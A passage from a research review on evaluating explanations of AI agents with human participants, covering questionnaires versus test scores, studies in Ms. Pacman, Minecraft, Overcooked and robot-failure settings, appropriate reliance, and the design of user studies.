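Self-report measures record what people think of an explanation, or how well they believe they understood it. They are easy to collect because the researcher doesn't need to establish a right answer, but they can differ from test scores. In the driving study, people found simplified text more useful than the decision tree, though they answered more questions correctly with the tree. GPT-4's explanations of its own answers raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy.

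### What the questionnaires ask

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, defined explanation satisfaction as how far users *feel* that they understand a system. Their scale has eight statements, and *Features of Explainability* (2022) lists them all in a version adapted to an app. People rate how much they agree that they understand how the app works; that the explanation is satisfying, detailed enough, complete and useful to their goals; and that it shows them how to use the app, how accurate the app is and when to trust it.

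Hoffman and colleagues checked the scale in two ways. They asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers whether each statement was essential, and dropped one about irrelevant details that many found confusing. Eight volunteers then used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a difference just short of significance (p < .08). Eight statements rated from 1 to 5 can total at most 40, so the volunteers must have used a different version of the scale. Neither check tested whether the satisfied volunteers understood the technology. A later version of the article, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), acknowledges that people may feel satisfied when their understanding is flawed.

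The same article presents a trust scale, also with eight statements. One is "I am wary of the tool", which counts against trust. Another is that the user can count on the tool "to be correct all the time". Someone who agrees with that about an agent that is right 60% of the time trusts it too much, so a higher trust score is an improvement only if the agent is reliable enough to justify it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed the bias.

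Technology-acceptance questionnaires cover whether a person finds a system useful, finds it easy to use and intends to use it. They go back to 1980s research on office software. Participants in the driving study answered questions about usefulness and ease of use.

Unlike the other ratings, confidence ratings are something researchers can check. If a passenger is 90% sure of each of ten predictions about a car, roughly nine should be right. Most studies use verbal options such as "very confident" instead of percentages, so they can only check whether accuracy rises with confidence.

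Ratings are good evidence of what people prefer and whether they are willing to use something, but papers often report them as measures of understanding, for which they are poor evidence. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists measures of "understanding" that include agreeing with "I understand how the AI system made the above assessment" and naming the three factors that most influenced a cancer diagnosis, but only the naming task has a right answer. Gyevnar and Towers add that ratings may depend on how a question is phrased and who answers it, and that researchers often use Hoffman and colleagues' recommendations without a grounding in survey design.

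### Four explanations of Ms. Pacman agents

Towers and colleagues collected ratings and test scores from the same people in their goal-identification experiment, published in October 2025. They recruited 100 participants online in North America and the UK, and trained four Ms. Pacman agents with different goals:

| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
| Eat power pills and ghosts | +1 for each pill or ghost |
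| Survive | +0.5 for each time step alive |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each time step alive |

Everyone answered four questions about an agent's goal with each type of explanation, and rated their confidence in every answer. The explanations were:

- **Video:** a clip of what the agent did in a similar situation during training.
- **Forecast rewards:** a chart and a short text describing the reward the agent expected at each of the next 40 time steps.
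- **Next action:** a sentence naming the agent's next move.
- **Saliency map:** a heat map for the agent's next move.

After the four questions on each type, participants used a 1-to-5 scale to rate their overall confidence, how easy that type made it to identify the goal, and how well it helped them understand the goal.

| | Right answers | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
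| Video | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Forecast rewards | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each percentage covers 400 answers and has a margin of error of four or five points, so people did not clearly beat guessing with the next-action sentence or the saliency map. Yet they rated the sentence second for understanding, close behind the video. A researcher who had only the ratings would have correctly picked the video as the best, but would have ranked the forecast rewards last.

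The forecast rewards came second in accuracy mainly because of one goal. People identified the agent that was trying to lose a life 50.5% of the time, and the other three agents about 30% of the time on average. That agent was easier to identify because its forecasts had a minus sign, whereas the other goals all produce positive rewards. An agent that expects to survive should forecast a reward of 0.5 at every step, while one that hunts ghosts should forecast rewards at only a few steps. To tell these agents apart, participants had to know how each goal is rewarded and match that to the chart. Towers and colleagues suggest that participants gave this explanation low ratings because it is so technical.

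The other explanations also worked better for some agents than for others. With the next-action sentence, people identified the surviving agent 46.5% of the time, but they chose "survive" for 36% of all the questions, so their habit of giving that answer accounts for much of their success. With the video, they recognised the agent that ate power pills and ghosts 69.3% of the time but the one that ate dots only 40.5%, often mistaking the second for the first. With the saliency map, the most common answer for every agent was wrong. For instance, people most often thought the agent trying to lose a life was trying to eat dots. They seem to have read a purpose into the highlighted objects, as the researchers who used such maps as evidence did.

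### Whether confident people were right

This table gives the percentage of right answers at each level of confidence, with the number of answers in brackets:

| | Very unconfident | Unconfident | Neutral | Confident | Very confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 80.0% (5) | 31.2% (32) | 48.9% (92) | 55.9% (213) | 60.3% (58) |
| Forecast rewards | 56.2% (16) | 30.6% (72) | 32.6% (132) | 36.9% (149) | 35.5% (31) |
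| Next action | 55.6% (9) | 28.6% (42) | 28.7% (129) | 29.7% (172) | 20.8% (48) |
| Saliency map | 21.4% (14) | 16.9% (83) | 25.2% (115) | 23.8% (143) | 24.4% (45) |

People were confident or very confident in more than half of their 1,600 answers, and only 38% of those answers were right.

With the next-action sentence, people's confidence did not predict their accuracy. Towers and colleagues say that accuracy fell as confidence rose, but the figures don't really support that. People got 10 of the 48 "very confident" answers right (20.8%), where guessing would average 12, and accuracy was almost the same at the three middle confidence levels, which include 86% of the answers.

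When people saw the video, their more confident answers were more often right, apart from five "very unconfident" answers, four of which were right. Perhaps people can judge how well they are doing only when the explanation contains enough information to answer the question.

Towers and colleagues acknowledge that they asked only four questions per explanation and had no attention checks after the opening comprehension questions. They also report that several participants said the task or the explanations confused them, and that the agents sometimes played in ways that didn't serve their own goals. No participants answered the questions without an explanation, so the scores can only be compared with guessing.

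The test also favours explanations about the future. A video and a forecast extend over many time steps, as a goal does, while the sentence and the saliency map cover a single move. The sentence would have revealed the answer on a next-action test. The results are therefore better evidence about how ratings relate to scores than about which format is best in general.

### Clear wording and empty explanations

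A sentence like "Ms. Pacman will move left" is easy to read, and people may mistake that ease, which psychologists call fluency, for an understanding of the agent. The timing data are consistent with this, since right answers took longer than wrong ones with the next-action sentence. People who answered correctly may have stopped to work out which goal the move would serve, while the others may have moved on once they understood the sentence.

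Numbers can have a similar effect. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) describes a study in which people with and without an AI background put unwarranted faith in numerical explanations. A Q-value of 2.47 looks precise even if the agent's estimate of future reward is poor.

Researchers can test for such effects with "placebic" explanations, such as "The agent moved left because that was the best move," which sound like explanations but contain no useful information. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared these with actionable explanations, which people can apply to a problem. Actionable explanations led to better test scores, but people reported satisfaction with placebic explanations too, and satisfaction was only weakly correlated with performance. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) also found that actionable explanations helped people perform better, although their advantage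 over no explanation was not always significant. It concludes that a study relying on questionnaires might have found actionable explanations, placebic explanations and no explanation equally good.

People can also feel that they understand a wrong explanation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varied how often explanations were correct, then had people predict an AI's decisions and rate five statements adapted from Hoffman and colleagues' scale. When the explanations were fully correct, 59% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When 70% were correct, 40% of people still agreed, as did 37% when 55% were correct, although people's predictions were much less accurate.

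The five ratings correlated strongly with each other (.65 to .83) but weakly with accurate predictions (.24 at most). At .24, a rating accounts for roughly 6% of the variation in accuracy. The five ratings seem to reflect a single general impression, so their agreement with each other, which researchers often use to defend a questionnaire, is weak evidence that they measure understanding. Ratings were related to accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, so a researcher would have to know that the explanations were correct before using the ratings as a sign of understanding.

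### An explanation that "makes sense"

*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, July 2026) relied entirely on ratings. Its agent assigns nurses to shifts while trying to follow rules about staffing and personal preferences. (The paper calls these rules "policies", a word this report uses differently.) To explain a decision, a program forces the opposite decision and reports which rules the new schedule would break. For example, if a nurse called Zelda didn't have 3 February off, the schedule would violate her preference for having Saturdays off.

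The researchers showed 12 people two explanations and asked whether each made sense. Nine people said yes to each straight away, and most of the others said yes after rereading.

The second explanation was about why a nurse called Howard did not have the day shift on 8 February. It said that every possible schedule with Howard on that shift would break a rule, and gave one example, in which another nurse, Yanni, would lose the shift she preferred. But the program had stopped searching after five seconds, before checking every schedule, so the statement might be false. A note added that other schedules might break different rules, but not that one might break none. All 12 people said the explanation made sense, three of them after rereading it. They had no way to discover the problem and weren't asked to look for one.

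A performance test could have asked what would happen to Howard's shift if Yanni began to prefer nights.

### The illusion of understanding

People tend to believe they understand how things such as zips and helicopters work until they have to explain them. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations of an AI create the same illusion. The AI, a classifier, predicted whether borrowers would fail to repay a loan. Participants saw a table of 16 loan applications in which red shading marked details that raised the predicted risk and blue marked details that lowered it.

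Forty people took part with a moderator present, and another 107 took part online on their own. Most had little or no practical knowledge of AI. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages:

| Average rating | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not measured | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing in writing how the AI works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
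| After a test of eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Explanations made the online group feel that they understood more, but their final ratings were lower than the ones they gave before seeing any explanations. On the test, people with a moderator averaged 2.85 correct answers out of 8, and people online averaged 2.66. Guessing would give about 1.9. Either they had learned something or they could predict some of the answers from common sense. It's unclear which, because no group took the test without explanations.

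People lowered their ratings after seeing their test results, but not after just taking the test. Writing a description lowered ratings significantly only in the moderated group, whose members spent 10.9 minutes on it, compared with 6.7 minutes in the online group. People apparently notice what they don't know only after they seriously try to explain a system or find out that they were wrong.

Chromik and colleagues suggest two causes. People may generalise from a few explained cases to cases that work differently, and they may confuse knowing which features matter with knowing how the features combine. Both could easily happen with an agent. For example, a passenger who learns that the highway car considers the truck's speed and distance may feel they understand when the car overtakes, without knowing how slow or how close the truck has to be. Researchers could get more realistic ratings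 by asking for them after people have seen their test results, but by then the researchers also have those results and less need for the ratings.

### Predicting an AI and deciding with its help

People's preferences can also depend on the task. Buçinca and colleagues showed people pictures of 24 meals and told them an AI would judge whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of a meal's nutrients. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time. Some of its explanations showed four similar meals, and others listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Everyone who got explanations saw both kinds.

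In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues call this a proxy task, because it stands in for the decision an AI is supposed to help with. In another experiment, people made the judgement themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's recommendation and an explanation.

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Making the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by most people | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
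| Trusted more by most people | Similar meals (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong: similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong: ingredients | 41% | 48% |

People who made the judgement themselves preferred the lists of ingredients, but were significantly worse at catching the AI's mistakes with these lists (p = .01). A designer who followed their preferences in a real application would choose the less safe explanation.

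The prediction test would not have prevented this mistake, because people predicted the AI equally well with both kinds of explanation. Performance measures can therefore mislead too, which matters because most tests of explained agents measure how well people predict what the agent will do.

Buçinca and colleagues think effort explains the difference. People who have to predict the AI must study its explanations, and may prefer the ones that take less thought. Participants in the prediction experiment rated lists of ingredients as more demanding. People who are judging a meal can ignore a demanding explanation and accept the recommendation, perhaps with the impression that the AI is competent. A small follow-up study supports this account. Eleven people judged meals while thinking aloud, which forced them to pay attention to the explanations. Eight of them preferred the similar meals, as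 people in the prediction experiment had.

The two main experiments used different people and slightly different explanations, so the task may not be the only reason preferences reversed. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both and obtained the same main results. The study didn't involve an agent that acts over time, and studying every explanation of such an agent's behaviour would take even more effort.

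### Why ratings are still worth collecting

People can ignore an explanation they dislike, and then it can't help them. Buçinca and colleagues recommend using ratings to complement performance measures. They note that preference and trust may predict whether people intend to pay attention to an AI and its explanations.

An explanation's appeal can affect how much it helps users overall, because it affects how many people read it. Suppose one explanation raises accuracy by 20 percentage points among people who read it, but only one in five do. Across all users, the gain is 4 points. A more appealing explanation that raises readers' accuracy by only 8 points, but that four in five people read, produces a gain of 6.4 points. A test in which everyone has to read the explanation would rank the first one higher, even though the second produces the larger gain across all users.

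Low ratings can also show where an explanation needs work. The forecast rewards in the Ms. Pacman experiment contained information about the agent's goal, but people found them hard to use. A plainer chart, or a reminder of how each goal is rewarded, might have improved both the ratings and the scores. People's own reports are also the most direct evidence for some questions, such as how mentally demanding an explanation feels.

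People may not use the explanations they say they would use. If an explanation is optional, researchers can record how many people open it, how long they spend on it and whether they return to it for later decisions.

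## Using explanations to work with an agent and find its faults

People may read and understand an explanation and still act no better than before. To find out whether it helps them act better, researchers have to give them a task that involves the agent, such as acting alongside it, finding and repairing its errors, or deciding when to rely on it. Each task has its own measures, and people can do well on any of these measures without understanding the agent.

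| Job | What researchers measure | How people can score well without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Acting alongside the agent | Team score, finishing time, conflicts between partners | One partner is good enough to carry the team |
| Finding or repairing errors | Faults found, false reports, correct fixes | The explanation names the fix |
| Deciding when to rely on it | Right actions accepted, wrong actions rejected | The agent is usually right, so accepting everything works |

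### What a team score measures

Gyevnar and Towers suggest measuring the quantity or quality of a team's work and counting how often partners come into conflict by misinforming each other, attempting the same job or getting in each other's way. In their grid world, a person could play the villager while the agent controls the soldier. If the soldier announces that it is crossing the bridge because a skeleton is coming from the south, the person can move the villager closer so that it is easier to protect.

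Neither the number of conflicts nor the score is enough alone. A villager who stands beside the soldier all game is safe and causes few conflicts, but may get no farming done. A high score may only mean that the soldier protects villagers well wherever they go. Even if explanations raise the score, they may do so without improving understanding, since an instruction like "Come here" might work as well as any account of the soldier's plans. Researchers could check for understanding by adding a prediction test, or by changing the game so that the same instruction no longer helps.

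### Building a house with a robot partner

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) tested understanding and teamwork in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things. A person and a simulated robot had to finish a house as quickly as possible, but only the person could build. The robot gathered wood and stone, made tools and planks, and left its spare materials in a chest.

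The robot used two small decision trees with four leaves each. One guessed whether the person was building, chopping or crafting, and the other used that guess to choose the robot's next job. The researchers designed the trees by hand and gave the robot a different job-choosing tree at each of five stages. People always had a view of the game through the robot's eyes, and there were three explanation conditions:

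- **None:** only the two views of the game.
- **Status:** a short phrase such as "Craft Axe", taken from the leaf the robot had reached.
- **Decision tree:** the tree itself, with the current path highlighted.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play in each condition, without taking part, and answered multiple-choice questions every two minutes. Explanations made no significant difference to answers about what was happening at that moment. Both kinds of explanation improved answers about what the robot could do and what it took into account, and the tree helped more than the status phrase. Only the tree significantly improved people's predictions of what the robot would do next or if the situation changed.

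In the second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft built the house alone and then three times with the robot, once in each condition. Paleja and colleagues divided them into "novices" and "experts" by how fast they had built alone, so the labels reflect speed at Minecraft, not experience with AI. The 13 novices finished significantly faster with the status phrase than with no explanation or with the tree, and they were not significantly faster with the tree than with no explanation. The 17 experts were significantly slower with explanations than without.

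The format that taught people the most while they were watching made neither group faster when they had to build. Paleja and colleagues think that reading it took too much attention, and that experts could already guess what a helpful robot would do. In support of this, experts were faster when the display covered only the robot's choice of job than when it also covered the robot's guess about them. However, reported workload didn't differ significantly between conditions, so the explanation about attention is inferred from the building times. The researchers also divided people into novices and experts after seeing that solo times fell into two clusters, and 13 novices are too few for a firm conclusion.

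Choosing a format by people's ratings would have led to the wrong choice. People rated the robot as more intelligent and a better teammate with the tree than without an explanation, although it was the same robot.

### Short messages in a cooking game

Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, tested short status messages from an agent with a learned policy in Overcooked-AI, where two cooks share a cramped kitchen. The policy is hierarchical, with one part, the manager, picking one of twelve small jobs and other parts, the workers, making the moves. The manager's choice can serve as an explanation with almost no extra work, as in "I want to put onion in pot".

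The manager chooses again at every step, and people in pilot studies found constant messages overwhelming. The final version gave a message only if the person was in the agent's way, the job was essential, the agent had travelled a certain distance since the last message, or the job had changed. Messages were at least six seconds apart. One group read them on the screen and another heard them spoken.

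The 38 participants came from the academic community and were mostly experienced gamers. Each played four rounds of 80 seconds.

| | People | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 14 | 125.0 |
| Explanations, as text or speech | 24 | 114.2 |

The difference was not significant (p = .136). Based on the published figures, the true effect probably lies between a loss of 25 points and a gain of 4. A large benefit is therefore unlikely for players like these in this kitchen, but a substantial loss remains possible. The comparison of text and speech is even less conclusive, with a difference of about 3 points and a margin of error of around 19. Fernandes and Sardinha planned for only 30 participants because they expected large effects, and they acknowledge that the study was too small for the effects they observed.

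People who heard the messages improved by 11.2 points a round, compared with 8.0 for those who got them as text and 5.4 for those who got none. This could mean that explanations help people learn to work with the agent, but the differences could easily be due to chance (p = .236). Several people in the text group said they hadn't noticed the messages until later rounds, so their results partly reflect whether people look at text while cooking.

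The messages also went out of date. The manager sometimes switched jobs partway through, so the agent announced one thing and did another. Each message was true when it appeared, but a partner might already have made room at the pot before the switch.

### Helping a robot that has stopped

When a robot has stopped and needs help, people have time to read an explanation. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) studied what that explanation should contain. In the study's simulation, a robot had to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. It could fail for six reasons, such as the object being out of reach or hidden behind something else, and each had one fix.

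All participants saw six failures without explanations, then twelve more. For each one, they named the cause and suggested a solution. During the twelve, one group still got no explanation. The others got one of four versions:

| The explanation includes | Example |
|---|---|
| The failed action | "Robot could not find the object" |
| The failed action and the context | The robot couldn't find the object because something is hiding it |
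| The failed action and the last successful one | The robot scanned the objects in front of it but couldn't find the right one |
| All three | The robot scanned the objects but couldn't find the right one because something is hiding it |

The researchers recruited 80 people online and excluded ten who had made no mistakes in the first part, assuming they weren't novices. That left 13 to 15 per group. People who learned the context improved significantly more at naming the cause than people with no explanation (p = .001) or people who learned only which actions had failed or succeeded (p = .014). They also improved more at suggesting a solution than people with no explanation (p = .007), although the overall effect of context on solutions did not reach significance.

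Das and colleagues recommend including all three kinds of information. The evidence for including the last successful action is weaker than the evidence for including context, because the significant differences they report are between explanations that include that action and no explanation at all. The last successful action may add little to an explanation that already gives the context.

The explanation "Something is hiding it" almost tells the helper the cause. That would be a flaw in a test of understanding, but it is useful here because the helper's job is to get the robot moving again. It may not prepare anyone for the next failure. In a study of an agent's crashes, *ACTER* (2024) showed one group which earlier action to change and what the agent should have done instead, and showed another group only which action to change. Both groups then had to work out, without explanations, how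 to prevent new crashes. The first group succeeded 42.6% of the time and the second 42.2%, but the first group was significantly more confident (p = .034).

Das and colleagues also trained neural networks to write the full explanations and tested one on 41 people, using failures in a simulated office. People identified the causes of the failures about as well with its sentences as with handwritten ones, and significantly better than with none. Their solutions also improved compared with no explanation, but not quite significantly (p = .06). The researchers had picked the best of ten networks by its performance on the same office failures, so it might do worse elsewhere. On average, the ten networks wrote exactly the right sentence 82% of the time. Some errors would send a helper to the wrong place, such as giving a distant object as the cause when the fault was in the robot's navigation.

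### Reviewing an agent's decisions afterwards

A robot that has stopped has obviously failed. It is harder to find faults in an agent that is still playing, and few people in the earlier strategy-game experiment noticed the agent's "paranoia", even with reward bars. The same research group at Oregon State University later adapted the after-action review, which the US Army devised to learn from training exercises. It has seven steps:

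1. A facilitator explains the rules of the game.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. For each decision, the facilitator reviews what was supposed to happen.
4. The person assessing the agent says what did happen.
5. The assessor suggests why.
6. The assessor notes what this decision has taught them.
7. After the last decision, the assessor draws lessons from all of them together.

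People in two early studies told Dodge, Khanna and colleagues that the process helped them organise their thoughts. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) then reported a controlled test in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*. The 65 participants had played strategy games for at least ten hours and had never taken an AI course. They all looked for problems in the same diagram, which showed some of the agent's options in a StarCraft II game, its forecast of what would follow each, and its estimated chance of winning.

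The diagram contained ten known faults. In one, the agent predicted that its opponent would have two soldiers of a certain type in the next round, even though the opponent's only building for that type could produce just one. The faults arose naturally during training, but the researchers exaggerated some that were too subtle for people to notice.

The review group wrote down what the agent had done, why, and what they would change. They examined the diagram one row at a time and could label the problems they found. The other group wrote down only what the agent had done and searched the diagram in any order.

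| | With review (33 people) | Without review (32 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that matched a fault | 18% | 12% |

All three differences were significant. The share of faults found was about three times as high in the review group. Khanna and colleagues describe people in that group as almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but that figure is an odds ratio.

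This study is some of the best evidence that people without AI training can use an explanation to find an agent's faults. Both groups had the same explanation, so the gain came from the procedure, but it isn't clear which part of the procedure helped. The review group also spent significantly longer on the task, which may explain some of their advantage. Nobody searched for faults without the diagram, so the study doesn't show how much the explanation itself contributed.

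Even with the review, people missed about three-quarters of the faults in a two-hour session, and most of their reports matched none of the ten. Some of the unmatched reports may have described real weaknesses, because the researchers had told participants that anything they considered a problem counted as one. A company collecting such reports from customers would still have to check five or six to find one known fault.

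### Accepting right and wrong actions

Most people who use an agent can't repair it, but they can often refuse its advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition on which reliance is appropriate when people can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Suppose a doctor with no AI training reviews 100 doses recommended by a policy, of which 80 are right. An explanation makes every recommendation more persuasive, so the doctor accepts 90% of the right doses instead of 70%, and 60% of the wrong ones instead of 40%. In each cell of this table, the first number is without the explanation and the second is with it:

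| | Agent is right (80 doses) | Agent is wrong (20 doses) |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor accepts** | Correct acceptance: 56 → 72 | Over-reliance: 8 → 12 |
| **Doctor rejects** | Under-reliance: 24 → 8 | Correct rejection: 12 → 8 |

The explanation raises the doctor's correct decisions from 68 to 80, the same number the doctor would get by accepting every dose without reading anything. The doctor is no better than before at telling good doses from bad ones. The explanation prevents 16 wrong rejections but causes 4 wrong acceptances, so patients are worse off if accepting a wrong dose is more than four times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

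*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some researchers report reliance on good and bad outputs separately, while others combine them into a sum or a ratio. A sum would hide the four extra wrong doses. This danger appeared in Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, where people caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with the type of explanation they preferred.

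Accepting the AI's advice also doesn't always mean relying on it, because the doctor may have already chosen the same dose. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a method that records the person's own decision first, then measures how often people switch when they were wrong and the AI was right, and how often they hold firm when they were right and the AI was wrong. An explanation that merely persuades would raise the first rate and lower the second.

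Reliance is harder to score when an agent acts over time. If a passenger stops the highway car from changing lanes, the traffic develops differently, and nobody sees what the lane change would have led to unless a researcher runs both versions in a simulator. When a person and an agent share a task, there may be nothing to accept or reject. Someone relies on the Minecraft robot by leaving the mining to it, so a researcher would have to watch for people who keep fetching stone that the robot is already bringing.

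### Before, during or after the task

Reading an explanation takes time away from acting. The highway car travels at 30 metres per second, so it covers 90 metres while a passenger spends three seconds reading a sentence. In the cooking game, a player who looked away for one second at each message could lose up to 13 of the 80 seconds in a round.

Explanations during a task therefore have to be short and arrive when they are useful. The status phrase in Minecraft was short, and the cooking game's rules for sending messages were meant to get the timing right. Speech leaves people's eyes free and is harder to miss, but it could become tiresome over a whole shift beside a robot.

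Explanations given before a task can be longer and cover the whole policy, and people can still change their plans, as when a user reviews what a language-model agent intends to do. But people have to remember what they read. After the task, people have time to study what happened. Khanna and colleagues, for example, gave people up to 40 minutes for each decision. A review comes too late to affect that decision, but it can help someone decide whether to use the agent again, and for what.

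Some tasks have natural pauses that offer several of these advantages at once. The kitchen robot couldn't continue without help, so reading about the failure didn't delay the task, and the explanation could address that exact problem. Designers could create similar pauses by having an agent stop before any step that is hard to undo.

None of these experiments tested whether it matters when people see an explanation. The Minecraft task could be used to test this. One group would study the robot's trees before building and then work without them, while another would have them on the screen throughout. If the first group built faster than the second, the trees would be worth teaching, but reading them while building would be slowing people down. If neither group built faster than people with no explanation, knowing how the robot chooses its jobs may not help people build a house.

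## How a study is built: participants, comparisons and sample size

Most papers that propose a way to explain an agent don't test it on people. According to Towers and colleagues, Milani and colleagues surveyed 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning and found user studies in only 16. In a newer count, Saulières found them in 55 of 238 papers, also a little under a quarter.

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) gives a far lower figure for explainable AI in general, 0.7%, or 128 of 18,254 papers. That is probably too low, because Suh and colleagues read only the 253 papers whose title or abstract contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", and their search terms didn't include "user study", the usual term for this work. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI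 Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) found 220 papers with user studies from 2012 to mid-2022. Suh and colleagues also mention an earlier review of 300 conference papers, in which one in five tested their method on users, close to the share for agents.

Suh and colleagues found 128 papers that included a study, and 13 of them didn't report how many people took part. Many papers asked participants only whether they thought the method was explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors.

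Designing a better study involves a series of choices, which one example can illustrate. Suppose a company wants to know whether the invented decision tree for the highway car helps passengers predict what the car will do. Participants will look at pictures of traffic and pick the car's next action from five options.

### Who takes part

The company cares about passengers, but they are hard to recruit, so researchers usually settle for students or online workers. Students are cheap and easy to recruit, but they are young and well educated, and many of them play video games. Of the 116 people whom Boggess and colleagues recruited through university mailing lists, 76 were under 25 and only two were over 49. Online workers vary more in age and background, but some rush through the questions to get paid. Real users are best when researchers can recruit them, but Suh and colleagues found several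 papers that recruited only two or three experts in the relevant field, which is too few to measure anything reliably.

Researchers have to check that their participants are non-experts. Of the 152 papers in Peters and Carman's review that tested only lay users, 107 showed no sign that the researchers had asked about participants' technical background. Participants with that background may already know how to read a heat map or a decision tree, so a format could look easier to understand than it is for non-experts.

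A good screening question doesn't reveal which answer lets a person in. "Have you studied AI? People who have can't take part" gives paid workers a reason to say no even if they have. It is safer to list ten subjects and ask people to tick any they have studied. Knowledge of the task also matters, and *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a review of 121 user studies, recorded it separately from knowledge of AI. For the highway car, the researcher should ask whether people drive.

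Recording these characteristics can be worthwhile even if the study doesn't use them to exclude anyone. Towers and colleagues tried to predict people's accuracy from their age, gender, education and knowledge of AI and Ms. Pacman. The paper concludes that no characteristic predicted performance, but together they accounted for 22% of the variation between people, which is not negligible. Some of that will be chance, since with 100 people, ten unrelated predictors would be expected to account for about 10%.

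### What to compare the tree with

One group has to answer the questions with no explanation, but its members should otherwise have the same experience as the rest. If the people shown the tree also spend five extra minutes looking at traffic, that time could account for their higher score.

A second comparison group can get a placebo, such as the placebic explanations described earlier, because people may try harder or feel more capable just because they think they are getting help. *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, a news article from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, reports a 2024 study that found such an effect. One of the study's researchers thinks the effect has skewed many results in favour of AI systems.

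Research in social psychology found that people were more likely to grant a request that came with a reason, even an empty one. Eiband, Buschek and Krémer applied this idea to explanations of software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people used a prototype app that recommended meals with real explanations, placebic (empty) ones or none. Placebic explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as real ones, but a study with three groups and 30 people could easily have missed a difference.

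Later results are mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* describes one study in which placebic explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier, and another in which they increased trust only when people thought the explanation came from a human. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none. Researchers therefore can't assume they know a placebo's effect and leave out the placebo group.

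It also matters what kind of placebo people get. An empty statement can't mislead anyone. Another option is to use a real explanation of a different case, which matches the genuine ones in length and style. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) did this with explanations that a language model had written about another model's predictions. The task was to judge how large the prediction error was:

| Text shown | Answers | Right | Average confidence |
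|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Explanation of this prediction | 240 | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Explanation of another prediction | 240 | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Accuracy hardly differed. Participants were significantly more confident with the real text than with none (p = .002), and the difference between the placebo and no text was close to significant (p = .051). Without the placebo, readers might have attributed the rise in confidence to the explanations' content.

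This kind of placebo wouldn't suit the highway study. A tree for a different car would give people wrong rules, and anyone who followed them would do worse than people with no tree. The real tree would then look good by comparison. A better placebo would be a diagram of about the same size showing how the car's sensors connect to its computer.

If the company also wants to know whether the tree format itself helps, it needs a group that reads the same rules as sentences. The sentences are longer than the tree, however, and length can change which explanation works better. In *(when) Are Contrastive Explanations Of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, some people read a complete description of a policy, and others read only how it differed from a policy they already knew. The complete description was generally more effective when it was the same size or shorter, and no worse when it was longer.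 If people do better with the tree, a researcher should therefore say that the shorter format worked better, unless another group reads a text version as short as the tree.

### Separate groups or the same people twice

In a between-subjects design each person sees one kind of explanation, and in a within-subjects design each person sees several. Within-subjects designs need far fewer participants, because people differ a lot in how good they are at this kind of task and comparing each person with themselves removes most of those differences. If people's scores under two conditions correlate at 0.5, fewer than 20 people in total can give the same statistical power as two groups of 31.

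The drawback is that people remember what they have read. Someone who has studied the highway car's tree and then answers questions "without an explanation" still knows the rules. Always putting the no-explanation round first avoids this but mixes the effect of the explanation with the effect of practice, as in Hong and Roth's study of GPT-4. A crossover design, in which half the people start with each condition, balances out the effect of practice. *CausalXRL* used this design, with different questions in each condition. Crossover designs work best when an explanation helps with only one situation, because little then carries over to the next round.

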